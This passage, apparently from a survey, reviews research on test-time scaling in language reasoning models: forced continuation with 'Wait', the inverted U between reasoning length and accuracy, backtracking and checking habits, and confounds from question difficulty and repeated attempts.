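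On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, forced continuation raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, or from 15 problems solved to 17. Accuracy levelled off after the researchers had stopped the model from ending its reasoning six times, and doing so too often could send it into repetitive loops.

The choice of word seemed to matter. When Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the ending twice without adding anything, the AIME score stayed at 50%, and accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 advanced science questions, fell from 57.6% to 55.1%, so extra tokens alone didn't help. When they added "Wait", the scores were 53.3% and 59.6%. "Wait" often comes before a correction, so it may have made the model more likely to look for one. But the results with and without "Wait" differ by only one AIME problem and nine GPQA questions, which is weak evidence about any particular word.

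*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) objected that most of the rise in the curve came from the other half of the method, which ends the reasoning early to save computation. If a model normally needs 6,000 tokens and has to answer after 2,000, it scores low because its reasoning was cut off. Raising the limit to 6,000 restores the usual score but doesn't show that 12,000 tokens would be better. Adding "Wait" could raise scores, lower them or leave them unchanged.

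In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested three small reasoning models with much longer chains of reasoning. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. Accuracy rose and then fell across all three models and all three sets of mathematics problems.

Their explanation is that longer reasoning mainly makes the answers more varied. They illustrate it with an answer drawn from a bell curve and a reward that is highest at some other point. If D is the distance between the two centres, and the bell curves have variances σ² for the answers and ρ² for the reward, the average reward is

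1/√(2π(σ² + ρ²)) × exp(−D² / (2(σ² + ρ²)))

With D = 3 and ρ = 1, answers with no variation receive an average reward of 0.004. Increasing their variance to 8 raises the average to 0.081, because some answers land near the reward. At a variance of 99, the average falls to 0.038, because most answers land far away. The centre of the answers stays the same, so on this account the model has become less consistent without reasoning any better.

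Ghosal and colleagues found that the variety of answers grew with the length of the chain in the one model they checked. This supports the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because a model that corrects some mistakes and introduces others would also give more varied answers. Ghosal and colleagues call the early gains an illusion, but accuracy did rise, and the dispute is about what caused the rise.

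They also compared one long chain with several shorter ones from the same model, using a majority vote and the same total number of tokens. With 16,000 tokens, voting was up to 22% more accurate. Muennighoff and colleagues had concluded that longer chains use computation better than voting. However, they compared chains from their trained model with votes from the model before that training, so the training could explain the difference. When they gave their trained model several attempts, a guided search scaled better than both voting and one longer chain. The published token counts leave out the computation used by the process reward model that guided the search. The long chains also reached the length limit on 12 of the 30 problems, which lowered their score regardless of how good the reasoning was.

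### Backtracking and checking

Within a long chain, the model often searches for a solution by trying an approach, detecting a contradiction, returning to an earlier point and trying something else. According to Hu and colleagues, reasoning models explore and check more than the models they come from, and studies of the structure of their chains attribute the better results mainly to trying a wider range of solution paths, and less to making fewer mistakes at each step. The reasoning models also appear to use about as many layers for each token as the original models, so the gain seems to come from longer text rather than deeper computation at each token.

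Gandhi and colleagues (2025) identified four useful habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Models that already showed these habits improved with reinforcement learning and more computing time, while models without them struggled to benefit from the same training. Extra computing time therefore helps most when a model already has habits like these.

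Kang and colleagues (2025) found, however, that the reflection models wrote after a first answer mostly confirmed that answer and rarely changed it. Training on chains that contained reflection still made the first answer more likely to be right. Similarly, search in MuZero improved the network mostly by improving its training. Other researchers in the survey credit reflection with preventing reasoning from breaking down, so its value while a model answers is still in dispute.

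The written reasoning can also be a poor record of what the model computes. In controlled tests by Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), models gave right answers after invalid or irrelevant reasoning, and training on corrupted reasoning did little harm. Researchers can often tell from a model's internal activity whether its current answer is right, yet the model may keep checking as if this information were unavailable. Using this information better could save a lot of computation and might also prevent some right answers from being lost.

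### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema and colleagues, 2025) examines inverse scaling, in which accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer. The survey lists it among several papers that together suggest an inverted U, in which accuracy rises with the length of reasoning, peaks and then declines.

Repeated checking can produce such a decline. Suppose each check corrects a wrong answer 20% of the time and spoils a right one 5% of the time, and the model keeps only its latest answer. Accuracy then moves towards 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80%, wherever it starts. Five checks would raise accuracy from 50% to 73% on hard questions but lower it from 95% to 84% on easy ones. Accuracy can also rise and then fall on a single set of questions, forming an inverted U, if the early checks fix the obvious mistakes. Later checks then have less to correct but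 still spoil some right answers.

Hu and colleagues describe several ways this goes wrong in practice. A model may propose one approach after another without following any of them far enough. It may reach the right answer without identifying it as correct, then replace it. If a question lacks necessary information, a model may detect this early and then write at length about what the user might have meant. On trivial questions, some reasoning models write tens or hundreds of times as much as an ordinary model for almost no gain.

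### Harder questions draw longer chains

Comparing long and short chains of reasoning without accounting for question difficulty can make extra reasoning look harmful when it isn't. Suppose a model uses about 1,000 tokens on each easy question and answers 90% of them correctly, but uses 10,000 on each hard question and answers 30% correctly. The long chains would have lower accuracy even if the extra tokens improved the model's answers to the hard questions.

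*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) removed this difference by comparing solutions to the same question. It sorted five solutions to each question by length, then grouped the shortest from every question, the next shortest, and so on. The longest solutions were about twice as long as the shortest but no more accurate. Muennighoff and colleagues found something similar when they sampled answers from their model until one stayed below a length limit. Accuracy was higher under tight limits than loose ones, although the tightest limit took an average of 655 tries per answer.

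Comparing long and short chains for the same question still doesn't show that length causes mistakes. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that a short chain may have started correctly, while a long one had to recover from an error. Suppose half the chains for a question begin well, finish in 2,000 tokens and are right 90% of the time. The other half begin badly, and backtracking for another 6,000 tokens corrects 40% of them. The long chains are less accurate than the short ones, but the extra tokens raise overall accuracy from 45% to 65%.

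Forced continuation is a better test of cause because the experimenter decides when the reasoning continues. But it pushes the model past the point where it was trained to stop, and that alone may produce poor reasoning. *It's Not That Simple* notes that models trained with reinforcement learning learn to use longer chains during training, and perform best when they can use the full length that training allowed. The decline when "Wait" is added repeatedly therefore doesn't show that these models reason for too long when left to stop on their own.

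The length of a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable measure of a problem's difficulty either. Shojaee and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models wrote more as problems became more complex, up to a point, and then wrote less even though they had plenty of tokens left. Palod and colleagues (2025) found that the length of a chain often reflected how closely a problem resembled the training data rather than how much computation it required.

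### Reasoning effort in late 2026

The main experiments on forced continuation used models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Ghosal and colleagues' models had between 1.5 and 8 billion weights. The reasoning length at which their accuracy peaked is a poor guide to the best length for a current model, although the ways checking can fail may well be the same.

A current model's score can rise with reasoning effort or cost for several reasons. A higher setting may let the model finish chains of reasoning that a tight limit would cut off, give it time to correct mistakes, or allow several attempts and a choice among them. If the gain comes from finishing more chains, the score will level off once most chains can finish. If it comes from choosing among attempts, the score depends on the evaluator that chooses as much as on the model.

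More attempts can look like longer reasoning on such a curve. Suppose a model works on 100 unsolved mathematics problems, and each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success. It would solve three problems on average with one attempt per problem and about nine with three, even though no attempt is longer or better. Measuring the benefit of longer reasoning would require keeping the number of attempts fixed and changing only how long the model can reason in each.
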